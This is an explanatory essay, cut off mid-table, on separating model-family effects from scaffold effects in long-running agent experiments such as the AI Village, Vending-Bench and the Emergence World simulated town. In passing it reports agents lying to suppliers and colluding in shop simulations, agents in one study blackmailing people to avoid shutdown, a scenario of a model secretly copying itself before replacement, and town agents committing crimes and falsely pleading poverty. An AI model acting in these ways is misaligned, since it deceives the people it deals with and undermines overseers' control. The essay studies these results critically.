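# Separating model family from scaffold in the behavior of long-running AI agents

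## How agent villages and shop simulations work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. Since early 2025, several organizations have run agents built on competing developers' models for long periods and published what happened. In "villages", the agents share a chat room and pursue goals on the real internet. Other experiments put them in simulated towns or in charge of a simulated shop. Observers tend to attribute a personality to each model family, describing Claude agents as productive, Gemini agents as easily discouraged, and GPT agents as prone to drifting into spreadsheet work.

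A sketch of that kind attributes the behavior to the model. But an agent also has instructions, tools, notes about its own past and often other agents that send it messages. Any of these, or chance, could produce the same behavior. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the experiments work, down to what text a model receives at each step.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model takes in text (most current ones also take images) and produces text. A *model family* is all the models a developer has released in one line, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. A *model version* is a single release, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. The boundaries between families are not always clear; OpenAI's o3, for example, lacks the GPT name, but observers usually group it with the GPT models as an "OpenAI agent".

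A model on its own cannot click a button or send an email, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that makes up for this. It supplies the model's prompt (the text the model receives), tools and memory, and it calls the model in a loop. Many sources use the word "harness" instead. An *agent* is a model together with its scaffold.

Scaffolds range from a few hundred lines of code to elaborate products, and the choice of scaffold matters for any comparison between models. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe the simplest kind as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, guided by the task and by what has happened so far. They deliberately kept their own scaffold close to that minimum, noting that a more complex one can make a model more capable but may also favor some models over others.

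A *run* is one complete pass through a testbed from a fresh start. An *instance* is one continuing agent with its own accumulated memory. Starting the same model in the same simulated shop five times produces five runs and five instances, which share no memory. An agent left in a village for eight months is a single instance, and its notes may still reflect whatever went wrong in its first week.

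### One turn of the loop

The scaffold assembles a prompt at the start of each turn. In the AI Village, the best-known of the villages, the prompt at the start of a session describes the agent, the Village, the available tools and the current goal. It also includes recent chat messages, a limited stretch of the agent's recent computer history, and the agent's *memory file*, a set of notes that an agent writes and later receives back in its prompt. Kozobarich, who followed the project's daily runs as an outside observer, lists these contents in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

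The model then reasons about what to do and picks a single action. In the Village, that might be a click, a scroll or a message to the group chat. In a simulated shop, it is usually a function call, a structured request such as "send this email to this address". An agent's *action interface* is the means by which it acts, such as mouse and screen, terminal commands or function calls. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the history, and the next turn begins. If the model only writes text and calls no tool, the loop can still continue. In the original Vending-Bench, the scaffold replies with a reminder to keep going.

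After a few hundred turns, the history gets too long to give the model in full. The most text a model can take in at one step is its *context window*, measured in tokens (word pieces, a little shorter than an average English word). The scaffold may set a much lower limit, because long prompts cost money. *Compaction* means shortening or summarizing older text so that a long run still fits.

Vending-Bench and the Village handle older history differently. In most of the original Vending-Bench experiments, the model gets the last 30,000 tokens of history, and older text drops out. To keep a supplier's address for longer, the agent has to save it with a tool and look it up later. In the Village, according to Kozobarich, the agent pauses after 40 actions and chooses which facts, decisions or changed files to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues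 with the shorter version. The next session's prompt includes the updated file, so the agent starts from its own summary of events and, after enough rounds, from a summary of earlier summaries.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks emerging AI capabilities, launched the Village in April 2025. Each agent gets its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace with email and documents, and a place in the shared group chat. The agents can in principle do anything a person could do at a computer. The organizers give them goals, some collaborative and some competitive.

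The goals are open-ended. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's own review of the year, lists 16 goals from April to December 2025, each taking 20 to 80 hours of running time. The agents raised money for charity, ran rival merchandise stores, held debates, played chess, wrote Substack newsletters and tried to reduce global poverty. They received a new goal every one to four weeks. Kozobarich, writing a little over a year after the launch, says the goal changes every one to three weeks, and adds that every few weeks the agents may choose their own individual goals.

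The project grew from four agents running two hours a day in the spring of 2025 to seven running three hours that summer, ten running four to five hours in the autumn, and 27 running eight hours by the time Kozobarich wrote. A Claude agent in May 2025 therefore worked in a rather different environment from one in May 2026, with fewer other agents to read, answer and be distracted by.

Human involvement changed too. At first, anyone watching could talk to the agents in the chat, and people took an active part in the early charity drive and a live event in a San Francisco park. The organizers closed the chat to the public midway through the merchandise goal. From July 2025, they stepped in mainly to set new goals, or when agents seemed to give up or could not get past technical obstacles. They also changed the guidance, for example by telling agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans.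 They later added an automatic nudge for idle agents and a tool for searching the Village's history.

Most of the agents in 2025 used the same very general scaffold, with a mouse, a screen and a command line. But DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined late in the year and cannot process images, works only through a terminal. Kozobarich quotes one agent as "Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)", after Anthropic's coding tool, and another as plain Opus 4.5, which suggests that one model version has run in the Village under two scaffolds.

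The organizers do not reset the Village between goals. Each model has one persistent instance with one memory state, which Tekofsky lists as a limitation of the project. The organizers retire agents that cannot use the tools or that derail the others too badly, and a retired agent can return with its memory intact. Nineteen model versions took part in the first nine months. Viewers can replay sessions and read the chat, the agents' reasoning and their memories. This gives an unusually rich record of each instance, but Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment".

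### Vending-Bench

The shop simulations come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, and are much closer to ordinary experiments than agent villages are. The company also works with real shops, including the office store that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Backlund and Petersson published the original Vending-Bench in February 2025. They designed it around a job in which each step is easy but which lasts long enough to make staying coherent the hard part.

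The agent starts with $500 and a twelve-slot vending machine, which costs $2 a day to operate. It can search the web, read and write email, check its balance and look at its storage inventory. For physical jobs, such as stocking the machine, collecting cash or changing prices, it writes instructions to a sub-agent, a second agent that stands in for a human worker. Because older text drops out of its context, the agent has three places to store notes: a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries, and a database that it can search by similarity of meaning. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it sold and whether it has new mail.

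Other software simulates the rest of the world. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, the simulation looks up facts about that company and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a plausible reply. Every agent in the original benchmark, including those running on Claude or Gemini, therefore dealt with suppliers whose emails were written by a GPT model. This is easy to forget when reading about how an agent treated its suppliers.

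GPT-4o also supplies three numbers for each product: a normal level of daily sales, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. A formula does the rest:

expected sales = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor

The price factor depends on the elasticity and on the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10 percent above the reference would reduce sales by roughly 20 percent. The variety factor rewards a sensible range of products and can cut sales by up to half when there are too many. The simulation then adds random noise, rounds the figure, and caps sales at the machine's stock. Because of the noise and the variation in a model's own output, two runs of the same model can diverge early.

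A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. It uses about 25 million tokens and takes five to ten hours of real time. Most of those tokens presumably come from the model rereading its recent history, since about a thousand calls at up to 30,000 tokens each would total roughly that many. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

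An agent that uses many tools per day reaches the 2,000-message limit after fewer simulated days than one that mostly waits, so different models had different amounts of time to earn money.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since marked the original as deprecated and replaced it with a harder version. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* the starting balance is still $500 and the fee still $2 a day, but every agent now gets one full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. The length in messages varies instead, from 3,000 to 6,000. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, put the figure at 2,000 turns, against 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the same slide. (A turn can contain several messages, so the numbers need not conflict.)

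The scoring is simpler because only the bank balance on the last day counts, and unsold stock is worth nothing. The agent's prompt includes this rule. It also names the agent Charles Paxton, gives it an employer called Vendings and Stuff and a machine in San Francisco, tells it to expect no help, and sets maximum profit as the primary goal.

The agent's environment is harsher than before. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait and switch, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs based these problems on its experience with real vending machines. To compensate, the agents have better planning tools, including notes and reminders.

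The scaffold still trims old text, though the window is larger. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of the benchmark, gives the limit as 69,000 tokens with automatic trimming. This is a weak source for an important number, but the order of magnitude fits the design, in which an agent produces tens of millions of tokens in a year and can see only a small fraction of its past at any moment.

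The public leaderboard shows each model's average over five runs, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, republishes these averages. But Andon Labs ran each of the three new models six times for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

Andon Labs also reads the agents' reasoning, notes and emails for misconduct, which the score does not capture. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The first condition depends on the scaffold, because the same false email could count as a mistake if the scaffold had already removed the real price from the context window.

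### Vending-Bench Arena

In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location in the same simulated year. They compete for the same customers, which leads to price wars, but they may also trade or cooperate. Each agent still gets its own score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer 2026 contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could email one another under pseudonyms.

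Each run of the Arena is one game, and the September 2026 comparison had only four. An agent's conduct in a game depends partly on the other agents in it. For example, a model cannot join a price cartel if no other agent will take part. An Arena result is therefore specific to a particular lineup of agents, unlike a solo result.

Andon Labs still listed Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena among its current evaluations in December 2026. It also has a real-world benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs think up their own businesses and compete for profit.

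### The claims about model families

Six claims have come out of the Village, the shops and the simulated towns:

- Claude agents lead on real-world goals, as Tekofsky concluded from the Village's first nine months.
- OpenAI agents neglect the goals people give them and work on spreadsheets instead, also according to Tekofsky.
- Gemini agents despair, or in Tekofsky's word "catastrophize", and take systems to be broken when they are not.
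- Towns of Claude agents are peaceful while towns of Grok or Gemini agents are violent, a claim that goes back to Emergence World, an experiment with simulated towns.
- Some families earn more than others in shops, a claim that rests on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of Andon Labs.
- Claude models lie and collude in shops while GPT models do not, a contrast from Andon Labs, which had used earlier GPT models as its example of high scores without misconduct.

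## What it takes to attribute a behavior to a model family

The claim that Gemini agents despair because they run on Gemini implies several *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened under other conditions, in runs that may never have taken place. Another developer's model would not have despaired in the same scaffold with the same goal, notes and neighbors. Gemini would still have despaired in a different scaffold. The despair would also appear across Gemini versions, including ones that never joined the Village.

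A behavior can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If one Gemini version expresses despair in every scaffold, but the versions before and after it do not, the behavior belongs to that version rather than to the family. If every Gemini version expresses despair, but only when it has to operate a graphical interface, the behavior depends on both the family and the interface, and describing it only as a Gemini trait leaves out part of the cause.

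### Splitting a behavior into parts

Many behaviors come as a number, such as dollars earned, crimes committed or lies told in a run. One can write such a number as a sum:

behavior = overall average + family + version within family + scaffold + interaction of version and scaffold + run history + noise

Each term after the average is an amount above or below it. The family term is shared by all versions of a family, and the version term is how far one version departs from its family. The scaffold term is the amount a scaffold adds or subtracts for every model. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular version does in a particular scaffold than the earlier terms predict.

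Run history covers path dependence, such as when an agent writes a false note in its memory file on the first day and rereads it for months. Noise is the remaining randomness.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, split the variation in benchmark scores in much the same way, into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. They argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the scaffold and the interaction together account for more of the variation than the model does. Their evidence comes from coding tests, so it may not apply to behaviors such as despair or arson.

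The sum also treats the agent's surroundings as fixed. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a reporting framework that adds a third component to model and scaffold: the "world", meaning the workspace and the knowledge an agent can reach. In a simulated shop, the world would include the suppliers and customers.

Now take two models, A and B, from different families, and run both in the same scaffold. The difference between their results is

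(family A + version A) − (family B + version B) + (interaction of A − interaction of B) + differences in history and noise

Because both models had the same scaffold, the scaffold term cancels, but the interaction between model and scaffold does not. Repeating the experiment many times will shrink the differences in history and noise, but it will never separate the version effect from the interaction, because the two always occur together in a single scaffold. Similarly, testing only one version per family cannot separate what the family shares from what is specific to that release.

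### An invented example

Suppose that models A and B each run in two scaffolds and get the following scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |
| A's lead | 15 | −10 | 2.5 |

A researcher who used only scaffold 1 would report that A is better by 15 points, while one who used only scaffold 2 would report that B is better by 10. Both would be right about their own experiment. Averaged across the two scaffolds, A leads by 2.5 points.

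The interaction is the difference between the two leads, 15 − (−10) = 25, which is ten times the average gap. Scaffold 1 adds half of the interaction, 12.5 points, to A's average lead, and scaffold 2 subtracts the same amount (2.5 + 12.5 = 15 and 2.5 − 12.5 = −10). The first researcher cannot know this from one scaffold, because A would have the same 15-point lead there if it were 15 points better everywhere.

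Some interactions come only from the choice of units. If a scaffold doubles every model's sales, a shop that earned $100 gains $100 and a shop that earned $1,000 gains $1,000, which is an interaction in dollars but not in percentages. No rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can remove the interaction in the table, because the models' ranking changes with the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues call a two-by-two grid like this the minimal valid design for separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, provided that the tasks, scoring and stopping rules stay the same. A claim about families needs a bigger grid, with at least two versions of each family. Two families, two versions of each and two scaffolds make eight combinations, or 40 runs at five runs per combination. One run of the original Vending-Bench uses 25 million tokens, so comparing two families on that one task would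 take a billion tokens.

The public testbeds Vending-Bench 2 and the Village both cover several versions per model family, but each testbed runs them almost entirely in one scaffold. Cost probably explains much of this limitation.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Giving every model the same scaffold does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Similarly, an exam typed on French keyboards favors candidates who are used to them, even though everyone gets the same keyboard.

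Developers may train a model to use particular tools, with particular names, formats and error messages. If a scaffold shared by several models happens to have similar tools, it will suit that model more than the others. A scaffold can also suit one model's habits more than another's. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a scaffold that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They also cite a scaffold that engineers had tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. This case shows that the problem exists, but it is thin evidence of how common the problem is.

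A common scaffold is still worth using because it equalizes engineering effort across models, lets other people repeat the test, and keeps developers from picking scaffolds that favor their own products. Backlund and Petersson kept the Vending-Bench scaffold simple for similar reasons. But a ranking obtained with one scaffold holds only for that scaffold. Sometimes a common scaffold isn't possible, as with DeepSeek-V3.2, the Village's text-only agent.

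The case for testing each model in its best scaffold is that people mostly use models inside products built around them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Grok 4 scored 58.6 percent in a widely used research scaffold and 72 to 75 percent in xAI's own, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. Someone deciding whether to buy xAI's product would want to know how the model scores in xAI's scaffold. But differences between models tested this way partly reflect the skill of the engineers who built the scaffolds, and the "best" scaffold is only the best that anyone has found so far.

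In the invented example, A leads by 10 points, 70 to 60, when each model uses its best scaffold. The table therefore supports four defensible answers, each to a different question: A by 15, B by 10, A by 2.5 and A by 10. For a claim about a model family, the average and the interaction matter most, and a researcher needs more than one scaffold to get either.

Zhang and colleagues accept both a single fixed scaffold and a grid, as long as researchers disclose what they used. Disclosure is a minimum requirement. It lets readers see that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not how much of the gap the scaffolds produced.

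### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Some of the six claims are about ability and others are about disposition. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity, or disposition, as what the model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive a supplier but never do it.

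How much money an agent earns in a simulated shop depends mainly on its ability, while lying to suppliers, despairing and burning down buildings reflect its dispositions. The goal neglect claimed of OpenAI agents could come from either. An agent that leaves its goal to work on a spreadsheet may prefer spreadsheets, or it may have failed at everything else it tried.

An agent's values and its ability are easy to confuse because either can explain the same outcome. An agent may never steal because it is honest, or because it hasn't worked out how the stealing tool works. Similarly, bankruptcy may result from managing money badly or from refusing profitable deals that the agent considered dishonest. Counting crimes or dollars doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so one has to read what the agent attempted, and preferably its reasoning too.

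The distinction between ability and disposition also affects the choice of scaffold. Using each model's best scaffold makes sense for measuring ability, where more is better, but little sense for measuring a disposition. If engineers searched for the scaffold in which Gemini despairs least, they would learn how much a scaffold can reduce despair, but very little about whether Gemini tends to despair. It is better to test for a disposition in a range of ordinary scaffolds and report how often the behavior appears in each.

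### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than observing its behavior over a long run. Many tests do this by giving a model a short description of a dilemma, asking how it would respond, and scoring its answer for safety or ethics. If the answers predicted behavior, researchers could use these tests to find out which models commit arson instead of running a simulated town for 15 days.

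Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's responses to described situations do not support predictions about its behavior in real situations once it has a scaffold. Tests used for such predictions assume that the responses carry over, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call *scaffold-generalization*. They see four places where it could fail: the input, the output, the processing between them, and the continuing interaction with an environment.

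One example is a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to answer whether it will. An agent at the same company would get a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the email was about its own replacement, and nobody would present it with a choice between copying itself and not. Copying itself would take a series of small steps, most of them harmless in isolation, with feedback after each one. Its scaffold might also have it write plans and keep notes, which a model answering a single question doesn't do.

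Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect empirical evidence that supports the same conclusion, though they call it preliminary and concede that the question is still open. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so at least some of the answers must be wrong as predictions of what the model will do. Models that refuse a harmful request in a chat often carry it out as agents. In one cited experiment, developers used a standard training method on a misaligned model, and it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

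This evidence falls short of what is needed to compare families. Most of it shows that agents behave differently from bare models, which is a scaffold effect in the sum above. If acting as an agent made every model worse by the same amount, a questionnaire would get the level wrong but could still get the ranking right. Only an interaction between family and scaffold would change the ranking. In one cited study, agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96 percent of cases, to avoid a shutdown. That looks more like a shared shift than a difference between families. Questionnaires might therefore still be useful for ranking families, but someone would have to demonstrate this by running the agents as well.

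### Emergence World

The most famous comparison of model families as agents is Emergence World, a simulated town built by the startup Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and a clock and weather that follow New York's. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each has a name, a profession such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and access to more than 120 tools, and can act only by calling them.

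On every turn, the scaffold assembles a prompt with the agent's role, relationships, memories, location and current needs. Energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging takes ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also propose laws, including the permanent removal of another agent, and a proposal passes with 70 percent approval.

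Three of the tools let agents punch, steal credits and set buildings on fire. Their descriptions state that these acts are illegal, and Akkil and colleagues count each successful use as a crime.

Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. Emergence AI ran each setup several times and published one representative run of each. The crime counts for the four single-model towns come from the company's original blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

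| Model in the town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | Crime still rising when the run ended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | All dead after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | No votes; all dead within seven days |

News outlets reported the results of specific model versions as results for whole model families. The headline of a Fortune article, Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, named only Claude and Grok, but the text gave the versions. Gizmodo introduced the Grok result by calling the model "known for lacking guardrails", which tied the result to the developer's existing reputation. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal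 Collapse in Simulation* (2026), attributed the collapse to "Grok AI" as a whole and listed Gemini among the models that "maintained order", although Gemini's town had 683 crimes.

The totals are also misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's town had 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's had 683 in 15, so both averaged about 46 a day. Akkil and colleagues put violations at 4.6 percent of all actions for Grok and 5.3 percent for Gemini. The two towns were about equally violent while they lasted, but differed in that the Grok agents died.

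The argument from these results to a claim about families has three steps:

1. The four towns differed only in their model.
2. So the model caused the difference in crime.
3. So the model family caused it.

### Was the model the only difference?

The GitHub page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* calls the model "the only variable". This is close to true, and Emergence World is much better controlled than the Village. The map, roles, rules, tools and starting resources were all the same, but a few other things changed along with the model.

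The prompt contains the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name, so swapping the model also changes what the agent is told about itself. Language models are trained on a lot of text about Grok and Claude, and an agent told that it is Grok might act in line with Grok's reputation. Nobody knows whether this happened, though leaving out the line would easily have ruled it out.

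Akkil and colleagues also left the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each word) and the context window at each vendor's default. The Grok town ran on a version whose identifier ends in "non-reasoning", meaning that it answers without first working through the problem at length. The other three models' identifiers have no such label. If Grok's agents had less opportunity to reason before acting, their crimes may be partly due to a setting that the experimenters could have changed.

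Each town replaced all ten agents at once, so every agent also got nine new neighbors. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent robbed Anchor, who responded with threats. When one crime sets off another, the two are not independent observations, and a fairly small difference in how readily a model's agents start fights could grow into a huge difference between towns. The gap between 683 and 0 is therefore a poor measure of how much the models differ. In the mixed town, violations by Grok agents fell to 0.4 percent of their actions.

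### Did the model cause the crime?

Akkil and colleagues give two answers on whether behavior can be attributed to the model. When they define their measure of crime, they write that a high count under identical rules means the tendency is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". But in their limitations section, they ask readers to treat the findings as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. Emergence AI's blog post has a similar disclaimer, shortly after it suggests that models optimized for creativity may be structurally prone to instability.

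The disclaimer understates the results in one respect. Each town had broadly the same outcome across several runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between zero crimes and hundreds. The results therefore support a narrow causal claim, that swapping Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Gemini 3 Flash in this particular town, default settings included, almost certainly changes the amount of crime.

The definition is wrong because keeping conditions identical does not rule out the environment as a cause. All four towns used the same scaffold, so the effect of the model version can't be separated from its interaction with the scaffold, and this scaffold contains many instructions that versions might respond to differently. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of the four needs an agent must keep up, and then adds that violence is criminal. The conflict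 mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's role description tells the agent to take what it can. The arson tool comes with the advice to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

The prompt both invites crime and forbids it, so one model may read it as a set of laws to obey and another as an invitation to play a villain in a game. All four models would presumably have condemned arson if asked directly, but the towns measured how each one handles this mixed prompt. If the prompt had only forbidden crime, the Gemini town might have been peaceful or might still have burned, and finding out would require a second scaffold.

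Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reports a different explanation from Emergence AI's researchers, who said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits. That explanation fits the Grok town poorly, since half of its agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

The results also mix ability with disposition. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its agents also cast no votes, hardly explored the town and failed to do what they needed to stay alive. They may have committed few crimes because they did little of anything, rather than because they were peaceful.

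In the Claude town, the agents clearly could act, so zero crimes is better evidence of a disposition to obey explicit rules, though not of honesty. When Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the credit records, they found the most confirmed deception in the Claude town. Agents there sent 18 messages begging for credits and claiming to have none when they still had some, compared with three such messages in the Gemini town. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one lie sent to five neighbors counts five times, and because a Gemini model flagged the suspicious statements and may have missed some from the Gemini town. Even so, the false claims are a reason not to treat the crime count as proof that Claude agents are well behaved.

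### Did the family cause it?

The study included only one version of each model family, so its data can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's behavior in its town is common to all Claude models or peculiar to that version. Developers reuse data and training methods from one release to the next, so some resemblance within a family would be unsurprising. But attributing a behavior to a family means claiming that its versions share that behavior, an assumption the experiment didn't test.

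The models also come from different tiers, which makes it harder to attribute the towns' behavior to model family. Akkil and colleagues call the four models "cost-tier-matched" and describe them as "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Those labels fit the Grok, Gemini and GPT models, but Claude Sonnet is the middle size in Anthropic's line, above the cheaper Haiku and below Opus. The family with the most orderly town was therefore the only one not represented by a budget model. A stronger model may simply be better at keeping track of the rules, its energy and the consequences of hitting people. In that case, a larger Gemini might also run an orderly town and Haiku might run a violent one, and the main result should have been reported as an effect of size.

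Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that flagship models might give different results and say they make no statistical claims about rankings. They plan to test more variants. On GitHub, Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4. As of early December 2026, neither results from that season nor a replication by anyone outside the company appears to be public.

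A second season would add a second version of each family, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence. If the Claude town again had no crime and the Gemini and Grok towns again had hundreds of crimes, the case for a family difference would be much stronger, at least within this scaffold. A different outcome would be harder to interpret because the new lineup changes version and tier together, and for Grok it also turns on reasoning. Any of these three changes could explain a peaceful Grok town. Rerunning Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on would cost less and would show whether reasoning alone makes the town peaceful.

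## How results change when only the scaffold changes

Emergence World gave all its towns the same scaffold, so nobody knows whether the Gemini town would have been as violent with a different scaffold. On shorter tasks, several research groups have swapped the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. Success rates changed by between zero and almost 50 percentage points, depending on the study.

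### Three scaffolds, three winners

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used it to test five models from three developers. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Each model had three attempts at 139 questions in each of three scaffolds:

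- *ReAct* is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* gives one model three roles. A planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a full plan without any tools, then start afresh and carry it out.

On the 86 harder questions, the models got the following percentages of their completed attempts right:

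| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 53 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 85 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first with the ReAct scaffold, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Opus's results vary most between scaffolds, by 28 points according to Starace. The table gives 29 because it leaves out a few more failed attempts.

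The table leaves out 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, that ended when Anthropic's servers returned an error code the surrounding software could not handle. If these count as wrong answers instead, the Opus swing halves to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 wins in Planner-Actor-Rater too. Counting them as wrong penalizes Opus for a fault outside the model, but leaving them out may inflate its score, because the error tended to hit attempts that had run long enough for the software to trim their history, and those may have been harder.

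ReAct also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so Claude's low scores there may be due to the tools and not the loop. The two planning scaffolds used the same tools, and neither Gemini nor GPT-5.5 lost any attempts to errors. The ranking of those two models still changes between the planning scaffolds, but the leads are only 3 and 4 points, small enough to be due to chance.

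All three Claude versions gained 19 to 28 points when they moved from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained 6 and 2, neither clearly different from zero. This looks like an interaction between family and scaffold, and the evidence is unusual because the study tested three versions of one family. The Claude versions did not all improve under planner-then-executor, where Opus scored far above its ReAct score and Haiku scored below its own. Haiku and Opus were 57 points apart in that scaffold, while the three developers' flagships were within 4 points of each other. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes in all of these tests to limit costs.

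### When the scaffold outweighs the model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, produced even larger differences between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a small set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of them using SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software engineering, and 34 percent using the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. The same change lowered GPT-5's score from 46 to 12 percent and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48 percentage points.

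Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold than in the other one, so a researcher comparing only these two models would have reached the same conclusion with either scaffold.

In the position paper that cites these figures, Zhang and colleagues also tested their thesis that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 software bugs. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The middle one shortens the history and retries failed calls. The full one also has the model check its work and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

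Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold's share of the variance averaged 18.5 and the model's 2.4, a ratio of 7.8.

The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of that ratio. Zhang and colleagues built scaffolds that range from deliberately bare to elaborate, but picked three models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a public coding leaderboard. Models that similar cannot produce much variance. The paper acknowledges this restriction and does not claim that the 7.8 ratio would hold elsewhere. The experiment supports the thesis as worded, but less evenly matched models could easily have reversed the result.

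The ratio is also unsuitable for comparing model families, because the scaffold effect cancels between models that share a scaffold. Splitting the published scores into a scaffold effect, a model effect and an interaction between the two gives variances of about 16.7, 0.6 and 1.8. The interaction has three times the variance of the model effect, so which of the three models leads depends mostly on the scaffold. Some of this interaction must be noise, since each combination of model and scaffold had only two runs. Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals in nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one bug in 200 attempts.

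A clearer reversal comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, and it involves Claude and GPT. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the percentages solved were:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57 | 49 | 8 |
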